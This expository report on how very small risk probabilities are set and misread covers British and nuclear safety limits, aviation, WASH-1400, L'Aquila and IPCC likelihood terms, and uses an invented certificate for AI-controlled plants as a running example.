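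Students given return periods judged a flood more likely when there had not been one for ten years, as if it were due. Those given only letters made the opposite error and expected another flood soon after a recent one. Those given percentages were least prone to either error. A second experiment with 803 people online showed the same pattern. People given percentages still overestimated the risk, though by less than the other groups did, and they were not much less concerned than those groups about the people living by the creek.

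The plants' certificate could become "at most one accident per plant in a million years", which may lead residents to think of an accident as a million years away. For the fleet of 5,000 plants, the same bound allows an average of one accident every 200 years. Reading the figure as a schedule would do most harm just after an accident, because residents would assume that the next one was remote. If the cause was a hidden defect in the shared software, the other plants would be in more danger than anyone had thought.

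Return periods may also encourage people to dismiss a risk. In *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, a survey of people in flood-prone areas, almost 15 per cent put the probability at zero when they chose from a list of categories, but 28 per cent said a flood would never reach their home when asked for a return period.

### One resident or the whole country

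Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person suffers the harm. Societal risk is the chance of an event that harms many people. Suppose two plants each have a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that kills everyone nearby. Twenty people live near the first plant and 20,000 near the second. Every resident has the same individual risk, 1 in a million per year, but an accident at the second plant would kill a thousand times as many people.

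The two plants can also pose equal societal risk but different individual risks. If an accident at either plant would kill exactly ten residents, the average resident's individual risk is 1 in 2 million at the small site and 1 in 2 billion at the large one. The invented certificate, which covers accidents that kill ten or more, describes the societal risk from a single plant. Residents can't work out their own risk from it unless they know how many people live nearby and how many would die.

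Slovic and colleagues think a similar difference may cause much of the conflict between motorists and safety officials. A motorist considers one trip, while officials consider all the trips in the country, estimated in the seat-belt paper at about 163 billion a year, of which some 47,000 end in death. Each side believes, with some justification, that its own analysis is correct.

Expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity and then added up, is the same for 50,000 separate deaths as for 50,000 deaths on one day. It is also the same whether the deaths come from independent accidents, a hidden defect or a bad update. Gasiola and colleagues add that a catastrophic but very improbable harm can count as "minimal risk" by this measure. They read the AI Act as putting severity before probability. The Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public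 places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case.

Giving readers both numbers has a drawback, because the societal figure depends on how many people are exposed. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, confirmed an earlier finding that people think they are less likely to be harmed when more people face the same threat, even when told the probability. Residents who learn that ten million others live near such plants may feel safer, although their own risk is the same.

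## How have regulators set and misread very small probabilities?

A regulator who receives the certificate for the invented plants, which puts the probability of an accident at no more than 1 in a million per plant per year, will probably want to compare it with an existing limit. For decades, British safety regulators have called a risk of death below 1 in a million per year "broadly acceptable". That limit is about one person's chance of dying, while the certificate is about accidents at a plant, so the match between the two numbers means very little.

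### One in a million for one person

The British limit grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Many experts thought risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public. HSE nevertheless published the guidelines for general readers as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and revised them in 1992.

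HSE started from risks that people already lived with. About 1 in 1,000 per year was the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, so HSE made it the limit for workers. For members of the public it set a limit ten times lower, 1 in 10,000, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It judged that spending money to reduce a risk below 1 in a million, roughly a person's yearly chance of being electrocuted at home, would be unreasonable. A man of 40 had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within the year, so an extra 1 in a million raised his risk by less than 0.1 per cent. To illustrate the number, HSE pointed out that a pound of sugar contains about a million grains.

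HSE justified this level partly by arguing that a risk this small doesn't worry people or change their behaviour, provided that it brings some benefit and someone is taking proper precautions. The seat-belt experiment is a reason for caution, because people who ignored the risk of one car trip took it more seriously when they saw the lifetime total. A risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years.

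HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to other industries. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable outside exceptional circumstances. Between the two limits, it is tolerable if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Below 1 in a million, inspectors usually ask for nothing more, although the law still requires any improvement that is reasonably practicable.

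HSE described these numbers as guidelines to be read with common sense, and gave gas deaths as an example. In the late 1990s, the average person in Great Britain had a 1 in 1.51 million chance per year of being killed by gas, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide. That is below the "broadly acceptable" line, but the risk was higher for tenants whose landlords skipped cheap safety checks, so HSE took firm enforcement action.

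The same document sets a separate limit for large accidents. It treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. This limit is more comparable to the invented certificate's bound, because both concern societal risk. It is 200 times as high, though for a larger accident.

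American environmental regulators use one in a million too, but for an upper-bound estimate of a person's chance of cancer over a whole lifetime.

### A limit quoted in the wrong unit

Researchers who write about AI often borrow these numbers, and the unit can change when they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the risk limits of older industries with the practice of AI developers, who mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. One of its examples is the UK nuclear industry, where it reports that the risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per plant-year. It attributes these limits to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which the 2026 paper cites for its aviation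 example, also gives these figures per plant-year, but it specifies the death of "a member of the public", a phrase the 2026 paper omits.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised January 2020) gives 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year as levels for an off-site individual's risk of death from accidents at the site. This risk is the total from all the site's facilities, and the limits do not use plant-years.

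A reader could misread the 2026 wording in two ways, with opposite results. The first is to take the limit as the chance that a plant kills anybody. Suppose 10,000 people live around a site and each has exactly a 1 in a million chance per year of dying in an accident there. The expected number of deaths is then 0.01 per year, or one per century on average. A reader who thought the limit allowed one death per million years would think it 10,000 times as strict as it is.

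The second mistake is to recognise that the limit concerns one person but apply it to each plant separately. A site with ten plants could then expose its neighbours to a risk of 10 in a million per year while every plant appeared to pass. ONR guards against this by setting separate levels for single facilities. It estimates that a facility that just meets the stricter of these gives the most exposed person outside the site a risk of about 1 in 10 million per year, a tenth of the level for the whole site.

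The error doesn't affect Ziosi and colleagues' argument, which depends only on such limits existing. It would matter if a regulator copied the number into a rule for AI systems. Most readers would have no reason to check it, since "per plant-year" looks more precise than "per year".

ONR also sets levels of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year for accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people, including those who die of cancer many years later. An operator can therefore meet the limit for individuals but fail the one for large accidents, or the reverse.

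Operators can also misuse a limit they understand. ONR warns its inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to get a number just under the limit, since a small revision doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, renames the lower level, until now called an "objective", the "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to view it as a target. The level marks the point below which more scrutiny would waste the regulator's time.

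The draft also asks for best estimates for comparisons with these levels, because HSE derived the levels from actual industrial risks. The invented certificate gives an upper bound instead, so a regulator who compared it with a British limit would judge the plants more harshly than nuclear sites.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the UK government, rather than individual regulators, should define a national standard for tolerable risk. According to NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government is taking forward all the review's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Meanwhile, HSE (2025) is republishing its framework as web pages and does not intend to change the principles.

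### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation's best-known limit is much smaller and has a different unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration said in 1988 guidance that the probability of failures "which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The European guidance on the equivalent rule, AMC 25.1309, explains where the number came from. Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each failure a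 limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The limit applies to one kind of failure in one aeroplane. If 1,000 aeroplanes of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year, and each has 100 possible failures exactly at the limit, the fleet would lose an aeroplane to system failure about once every three years. The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption. An aeroplane with 500 such failures could meet the limit for each one and be five times as likely to be lost to system failure.

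Measuring risk per flight hour also affects which equipment passes. Engineers divide the chance of a failure over an average flight by the flight's length in hours. If a fault can occur only on landing and has a chance of 5 in a billion per flight, its hourly rate is 5 in a billion on one-hour flights and 0.5 in a billion on ten-hour flights. The same equipment would fail the test on a short-haul aeroplane and pass it on a long-haul one.

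A plant running all year operates for 8,760 hours. At 1 in a billion per hour, its yearly risk would be nearly 9 in a million. That is almost nine times the invented certificate's bound of 1 in a million per year, although "one in a billion" sounds a thousand times safer.

| Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million per year (HSE, ONR) | One person's chance of death, at the "broadly acceptable" line |
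| 1 in 10,000 per year (HSE, ONR) | One member of the public's chance of death, at the upper limit |
| 1 in 5,000 per year (HSE) | An accident that kills 50 or more, at one major industrial site |
| 1 in 100,000 per year (ONR) | Accidents that kill 100 or more, at one nuclear site, upper level |
| 1 in 1 billion per flight hour (aviation) | One kind of catastrophic failure, in one aeroplane |

Like the certificate's number, the aviation figure is too small to measure, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers support it by analysing components with known failure rates and backup systems that fail separately. Software is harder to treat this way. In its nuclear guidance, HSE wrote that the lowest failure rate anyone could justifiably claim for safety software was about 1 in 10,000 each time the plant called on it. Testers can't try every combination of inputs,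 and a mathematical proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may be incomplete. HSE still allowed computers in reactor protection, as long as a simpler hard-wired system backed them up. That judgment is more than thirty years old, but the objection about specifications applies directly to a certificate for AI control software.

### Reactors and meteorites

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team examined two reactors in detail and used them to represent the 100 the country expected to have.

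The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to the valves, pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that accident. The team added up the probabilities of the branches that end with a melted reactor core and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors that is 1 in 200 per year, or about a 14 per cent chance of at least one melted core in thirty years. The study expected most of these accidents to cause no immediate deaths, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactive material or the weather would be favourable.

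Few people read the technical volumes, but many more saw the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers in charts and tables. Its most quoted result was that 100 reactors were about as likely as falling meteorites to kill 1,000 people in one accident, roughly once in a million years. It put an individual's chance of being killed by a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a motor accident.

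These comparisons counted only early deaths, from high doses of radiation soon after the accident. The study estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause 3,300 early deaths, then 1,500 cancer deaths a year over the following decades, or about 45,000 over thirty years. A meteorite impact would not cause these delayed cancer deaths. The summary gave the cancer figures in a different table and as a yearly rate, so readers had to notice them and multiply to get the total.

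In 1977, after complaints from Congress and outside scientists, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review its reactor safety study. In its September 1978 report, the group endorsed the study's use of event trees and fault trees and recommended that the NRC use them more widely. It couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The charts in the study's summary gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, and the group found the data too thin and the statistics too poor to support so narrow a range. Safety estimates for the Space Shuttle and particle colliders have had the same problem.

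One weak point was the study's handling of failures with a shared cause. Two safety systems that each fail once in 1,000 times will fail together once in a million times if they are independent, and once in 1,000 if one cause always disables both. When the team did not know where the true probability lay between these limits, it could multiply the two and take the square root, which gives about 1 in 32,000. The reviewers saw little basis for this rule. A reader who sees only the result can't tell that the true probability could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

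Lewis's group was harsher about the executive summary. It judged that the summary described the report poorly, failed to convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty in its probability, and so lent itself to misuse in public debate. The group also criticised the study's peer review and the obscurity of the main text. Even specialists struggled to follow a calculation from start to finish, so an expert who doubted the summary could not easily check it.

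In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. NRC staff could still use the study's fault-tree methods, and some of its individual results where the data were good enough.

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the study's figure implied about a 2 per cent chance of a core melting so soon. One accident can't settle whether the figure was wrong. The accident didn't contradict the meteorite chart either, since nobody died of radiation at the time. But many people had taken that chart to mean that a serious reactor accident would practically never happen, although the study put the chance of a melted core at 1 in 200 per year. The study had also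 drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, both of which played a part at Three Mile Island, and Lewis's group had complained that regulators were giving these too little priority.

In its 1988 report on British reactors, HSE calculated a chance of about 1 in a million per year of an uncontrolled release. The agency knew that its calculations left out some human errors and extreme natural events, so it told the public that the chance was greater than 1 in a million but less than 1 in 100,000. Other risk communication still compares unlike quantities. An Open University teaching page describes the risk that a UK nuclear power station releases radiation that kills 100 people as similar to the risk of dying from cycling 10 miles. This compares a societal risk, with no period given, to an individual one.

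### "No danger" at L'Aquila

The probability estimates at L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, were less precise, and the experts communicated much more directly with the public. By the end of March 2009, small earthquakes had shaken the city for months. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas, a method that seismologists did not accept. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck, the strongest so far.

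Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent members of the national commission on major risks to L'Aquila the next day. In a phone call police had recorded for another investigation, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. The experts talked for about an hour. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said an earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but nobody could rule it out. Others agreed that a swarm of small tremors was no reason to expect a large earthquake. They also noted that L'Aquila lay in one of Italy's most dangerous earthquake zones.

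Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head and a hydraulics specialist, gave residents a different message. He told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small tremors were steadily releasing energy, and he agreed when the reporter suggested that people should go and have a glass of wine. He recorded this summary of the experts' view before their meeting.

The claim that small tremors reduce the danger by releasing energy was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases some 2,000 times as much as a magnitude 4.1. A few hundred small tremors hardly reduce the energy available for a large earthquake, and a swarm slightly raises the chance that one will follow. The experts had said that the chance was small, but the public heard that it was zero, along with the mistaken claim about energy,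 which made the tremors seem reassuring.

At 3.32 in the morning on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Some families told prosecutors that they had always gone outdoors after strong tremors, as their parents had, but that this time they stayed in bed because of what officials had said. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, alleging that they had assessed the risk superficially and reassured people who would otherwise have protected themselves. Newspapers abroad often described the case instead as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake.

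In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts, since it did not hold them responsible for the reassurance, and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. The courts separated the experts' assessment from De Bernardinis's statement, but residents had no way to compare the two, because the experts had issued no public statement of their own and nobody signed the minutes until after the earthquake.

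### Publishing a low probability that changes

After the disaster, the Italian government asked an international commission of ten scientists, led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan, what forecasters could offer. Their 2011 report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, found no reliable way to predict a particular earthquake. But because earthquakes tend to cluster, forecasters can estimate how the probability of a large one changes from day to day. During a swarm, that probability can rise to 100 to 1,000 times its usual level, but it usually stays below 1 per cent per day.

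A probability that has risen sharply but is still low is hard to put into words. Suppose the usual chance of a destructive earthquake near a city is 1 in 100,000 per day and a swarm raises it to 1 in 1,000. Calling the earthquake "unlikely" is accurate both before and during the swarm, but hides the hundredfold increase. Calling it "a hundred times more likely" is also accurate, but could lead people to evacuate when there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that no destructive earthquake will happen that day. Readers need both the new probability and the usual one.

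They also need to know what decision the number is meant to inform. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. When the chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000 per day, the damage a day's precaution would avoid in an earthquake has to be more than 1,000 times its cost. Evacuating 70,000 people would probably not meet that standard, but a family sleeping in its car might. Jordan later argued that the officials at L'Aquila had let themselves be drawn into answering yes or no to whether a large earthquake was coming. Someone who has to answer that question when the chance is 1 in 1,000 will say no.

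The commission recommended that Italy keep its earthquake probabilities up to date and give the public open, regular information from an authoritative source, in quiet periods as well as during a crisis. People who see the number regularly can recognise a change in it, and amateur predictions can spread when officials say nothing. The commission also wanted authorities to decide in advance which precautions would follow at which probability, so that nobody had to improvise under pressure. Scientists would estimate the hazard, officials would choose the measures, and forecasters would have to test their methods against future earthquakes.

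California already had part of such a system. On 24 March 2009, a week before the meeting in L'Aquila, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck during a swarm near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. The state's advisory council put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more at 1 to 5 per cent over the next several days, and the emergency agency passed this on to local authorities. No large earthquake followed, but the council had not made a false prediction, because it had given only a low probability.

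Some seismologists think daily forecasts are a distraction. Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers argued in 2014 that preparedness should not vary from week to week, because stronger buildings save lives whatever the day's probability, and most of the people who died at L'Aquila were in buildings that could not withstand a moderate earthquake. Italian researchers nevertheless built a system that calculates weekly probabilities, though at first they sent the results to the civil protection authorities and not to the public. The US Geological Survey publishes forecasts after most American earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, giving the chance of further earthquakes of several sizes over the next day, week, month and year.

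## Do phrases such as "very unlikely" work better than numbers?

The US Geological Survey's earthquake forecasts give numbers, whereas the experts at L'Aquila called a large earthquake "unlikely". A word on its own leaves readers to guess the probability, so some agencies decide in advance what range of probabilities a phrase such as "very unlikely" stands for. A phrase defined this way is called a likelihood term, and a developer could use one in place of "at most 1 in a million".

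The best-known likelihood terms belong to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors two scales. One, the likelihood scale, describes how probable an event or outcome is.

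| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add three terms from the previous assessment where useful: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

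The confidence scale has five grades, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and amount of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. A grade is not a probability. For example, someone who has counted the marbles in an urn can have very high confidence that the chance of drawing a red one is 1 in 3.

IPCC authors who give a likelihood don't have to state their confidence if it is high or very high. "Very unlikely" with no stated confidence therefore implies that the evidence is good. If the developer of the invented plants used the phrase, a regulator who knew this rule would assume that the evidence about the plants was good too, but the plants' records don't show which of the three world models is right.

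The IPCC took about twenty years to reach this system, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the panel edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. In the first assessment, only the group on physical science used a formal vocabulary for uncertainty. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment, but author teams applied it in their own ways. Shorter guidance from the IPCC (2005) still let each working group choose its approach. The physical science group mostly used likelihood, while the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). The 2010 note was meant to end these differences, and the sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, also followed it.

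### Everything below 1 per cent

The lowest term on the scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability from 0 to 1 per cent. A chance of 1 in 1,000 gets the same words as a chance of 1 in a billion, although it is a million times as large. With 5,000 plants running the same software, the difference looks like this:

| Chance of an accident per plant per year | IPCC term | Average number of accidents |
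|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Exceptionally unlikely | 50 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | 5 a year |
| 1 in 1 million | Exceptionally unlikely | 1 every 200 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | Exceptionally unlikely | 1 every 200,000 years |

Each of these accidents kills at least ten people. A regulator who read only the words could not tell a fleet that kills 500 people a year from one that will probably never kill anybody. The words also could not help anyone apply the British limits for individual risk, because 1 in 10,000 per year (the most a member of the public should bear) and 1 in a million per year ("broadly acceptable") are both "exceptionally unlikely".

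The wording for the same plants can also change with the number of plants and years counted. Under the most pessimistic world model, an accident at one plant in one year is "exceptionally unlikely". An accident somewhere in the fleet has a chance of about 5 per cent within ten years, which is "very unlikely", and 39 per cent over a century, which is "about as likely as not". The lowest bands also overlap because each starts at zero, so it would be correct, if odd, to call a chance of 1 in a million "unlikely".

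Coarse bands cause trouble in climate science as well. The IPCC's sixth assessment judged it "very unlikely" that the world's land and oceans would turn from absorbing greenhouse gases to emitting them by 2100. The R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* points out that the total risk depends heavily on whether that means 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Because improbable outcomes can dominate a risk, Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to describe them with numbers where possible. The 2007 assessment left out the rapid break-up of polar ice sheets, although people building sea walls need to know the high end of the range of sea-level rise as well as the middle.

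In the 2010 note, Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer that authors with enough information state a probability range and leave out the likelihood term. A developer with a harm certificate always has a number to certify, so under the IPCC's guidance it should publish that number.

### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as intended. They recruited 223 people at the University of Illinois, 60 per cent of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values it could mean.

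One group got no guidance. A second could open the IPCC's conversion table at any time. The other two saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower part of it. The medians below combine the first two groups, who saw only words in the text, and separately combine the last two, who saw words with numbers.

| Term | IPCC range | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words with numbers |
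|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers who saw only words interpreted the extreme terms as probabilities closer to the middle. The typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The conversion table hardly helped with "very unlikely". Without guidance, 5 per cent of people gave a range for the term entirely below 10 per cent, compared with 7 or 8 per cent of those given the table. About half of each group gave a range entirely above 10 per cent.

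Putting numbers in the sentence worked better. The share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range fell from 53 to 41 per cent, and readers agreed more with one another. But the improvement was modest. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was still 17 per cent among people who had just read that it meant less than 10 per cent or a narrower range. Half of the people who saw numbers still put some of the terms in the wrong order, compared with 64 per cent of those who didn't.

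The researchers had rewritten some of the sentences to get enough examples of the lower terms, and three of the six contained two negatives, such as a claim that it was very unlikely that heat waves would "not continue to become more frequent". Such wording could easily confuse readers, but estimates did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives can't explain much of the error.

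The experiment did not include "exceptionally unlikely", the term that would apply to the invented certificate. If readers treated it as they treated "very unlikely", they would put the probability well above 1 per cent, the top of that term's range. Even if they took it to mean exactly 1 per cent, their estimate would be 10,000 times the certificate's bound.

A much larger study repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised it for an IPCC meeting on communication. Almost 11,000 people read eight IPCC sentences, either with the IPCC's table or with the range printed beside each term. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing numbers beside the words brought the readings closer to the IPCC's ranges, separated the terms more clearly and made their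 meanings more alike across languages. This is stronger evidence than the Illinois experiment because the pattern held in such different populations, but this study also tested no term below "very unlikely".

Budescu concludes that authors should always print a numerical range beside a term such as "very unlikely". This works better than putting the ranges in a table elsewhere, because readers often ignore the table. The same problem led Wintle, Fraser and Wills, in *Verbal Probabilities*, to test other ways of presenting the official scale used by American intelligence agencies.

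His second conclusion is that the IPCC should change the ranges to match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that many organisations have such dictionaries of probability words but few have tested them. They used American answers to set new boundaries between the terms, then checked them against British and Australian answers. About 40 per cent of readings fell within the new ranges, against 26 per cent for the IPCC's. That is a clear gain, but it would not help a harm certificate. People use "very unlikely" for chances well above 10 per cent, so a scale that follows ordinary usage is even less suited to a chance of 1 in a million.

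### Bad outcomes and the word "unlikely"

Readers also tend to interpret the same likelihood term as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Harris and Corner described this severity effect in 2011 in work on how the public interprets environmental risks. For the invented plants, a resident might take "very unlikely" to mean a higher chance in a sentence about an accident that kills ten people than in one about a small leak.

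The adjustment may not always go upwards. Severe accidents are usually rarer than mild ones, and a reader who knows this may lower the estimate. Patt and Schrag (2003) found that speakers and listeners interpret probability words differently, and that the severity of the event affects their interpretations. They suspected that the public would therefore underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. This could happen if listeners expect speakers to choose stronger words for worse events and discount the words accordingly. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that readers might adjust the terms for severity, but kept a single scale for all events. Whichever way a reader adjusts, the developer who chose the word cannot see by how much.

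"Unlikely" also directs attention to the event not happening. "There is a small chance of a flood" can describe the same probability as "a flood is unlikely", but it directs attention to the flood happening. Psychologists call this effect directionality.

In fill-in-the-blank experiments, researchers give participants a chart of past or possible outcomes, such as how far floodwater might reach, and ask them to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". Participants tend to fill in a distance beyond anything on the chart, as if "unlikely" described something that never happens. They don't do this when the sentence uses a percentage instead. Adding a percentage after the word, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", does not remove the effect, but putting the percentage before the word almost does.

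The IPCC experiments, in which the typical reader gave "very unlikely" a 33 per cent chance, seem to contradict this, but the tasks differ. People asked to put a number on the phrase choose one that is far too high, whereas they choose an outcome with no chance of happening if they have to pick one that fits the phrase. A resident who reads that an accident is "exceptionally unlikely" will rarely do either task, so it is hard to know in advance whether they will worry too much or stop thinking about accidents.

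The word "unlikely" can also lower people's opinion of the science behind it. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people, comparing negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability". Participants thought that scientists agreed less about outcomes described with the negative terms. One explanation, reported by Euronews (2025), is that people use "unlikely" in everyday conversation when they doubt or disagree with a claim. If a developer of the plants called a fatal accident "unlikely", readers might think that the engineers disagreed about it.

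### After the unlikely event happens

A forecast that an event is unlikely is not necessarily wrong if the event happens, since an event with a 20 per cent chance happens one time in five. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, tested how much trust forecasters lose in such cases and whether the loss depends on how they worded the forecast.

In their first experiment, 291 people recruited online read about a volcano. An expert described the chance of lava travelling 3.5 km from it as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated how much they trusted the expert and how knowledgeable the expert seemed, then rated both again after learning that the lava had travelled further than 3.5 km.

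The expert lost credibility with every format, but lost the most after saying only "unlikely" and the least after saying only "20% likelihood". Saying "unlikely (20% likelihood)" also led to a significantly larger loss than giving the percentage alone. People judged the forecast with the number first to be more correct than the one with only the word. The differences in credibility were moderate, with format explaining about 8 per cent of the variation left after accounting for other factors.

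In a second experiment, with 243 people and stories about a flood or a forest fire, the word again did worst, and the range "10–30% likelihood" did about as well as the single figure. A third experiment, with 246 people, found no reliable difference among 20%, a wide range and a narrow range. Jenkins and colleagues recommend using numbers for unlikely events wherever possible.

The experiments measured attitudes better than actions. Wording made no difference to whether participants in the first experiment would evacuate the nearby city. In the second, people were willing to pay more for home insurance after the disaster, but the increase was similar whichever wording they had read. The experiments therefore support using numbers for the sake of a forecaster's reputation, but provide no evidence that numbers help people make better decisions.

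A 20 per cent chance is also far larger than 1 in a million. A 20 per cent event is not very surprising, so a reader who understands the number has little reason to lose trust in the forecaster when it happens. An accident with a certified chance of 1 in a million per year gives much more reason to doubt the certificate. Suppose a regulator is 99 per cent sure that a plant's certificate is right, and thinks that if it is wrong the true chance is 1 in 1,000 per year. If the plant has an accident in its first year, the regulator should now be 91 per cent sure that the certificate was wrong. If the certificate had given a 20 per cent chance and the alternative had been 50 per cent, the accident would have raised the regulator's doubt only from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

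A developer who publishes a tiny number should therefore expect to lose trust after an accident, and would mostly deserve to. But investigators could use the number to calculate how surprising the accident was, whereas a developer who had written "exceptionally unlikely" could claim afterwards that the phrase included 1 per cent.

### Confusing confidence with likelihood

The IPCC's second scale also causes confusion. *Medium confusion* (2014), a Future Earth commentary by the science writer Jon Turney, gives an example from the 2014 report on climate impacts. The report's summary described the levels of warming that might trigger abrupt, irreversible change as uncertain, but added that the risk of crossing several such thresholds grows as the world warms. The sentence ended with the words "medium confidence". Turney found it hard to tell whether they applied to the growing risk, the uncertainty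 about the thresholds, or both.

Experts also have trouble keeping the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales apart. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, examined three special reports that the IPCC published after its fifth assessment and interviewed their authors about how they had used the scales. He describes persistent sources of confusion, and the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010 despite criticism that the distinctions between the scales were unclear. Confidence terms had also become much more common. Kause and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts who had written for the IPCC and found that they read a likelihood term as a wider range of probabilities when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Weak evidence often does leave a wider range of probabilities open, but the scales are supposed to measure different things.

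Some of the experts in Turney's piece defended having both scales. James Painter, who studied how journalists report climate risk, gave the example of improbable disasters. Policymakers may stop worrying if they hear only that the probability is low, but might pay attention if they hear that scientists have high confidence that the effects would be severe. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, also sympathised with the IPCC's attempt to describe both probability and the quality of the evidence.

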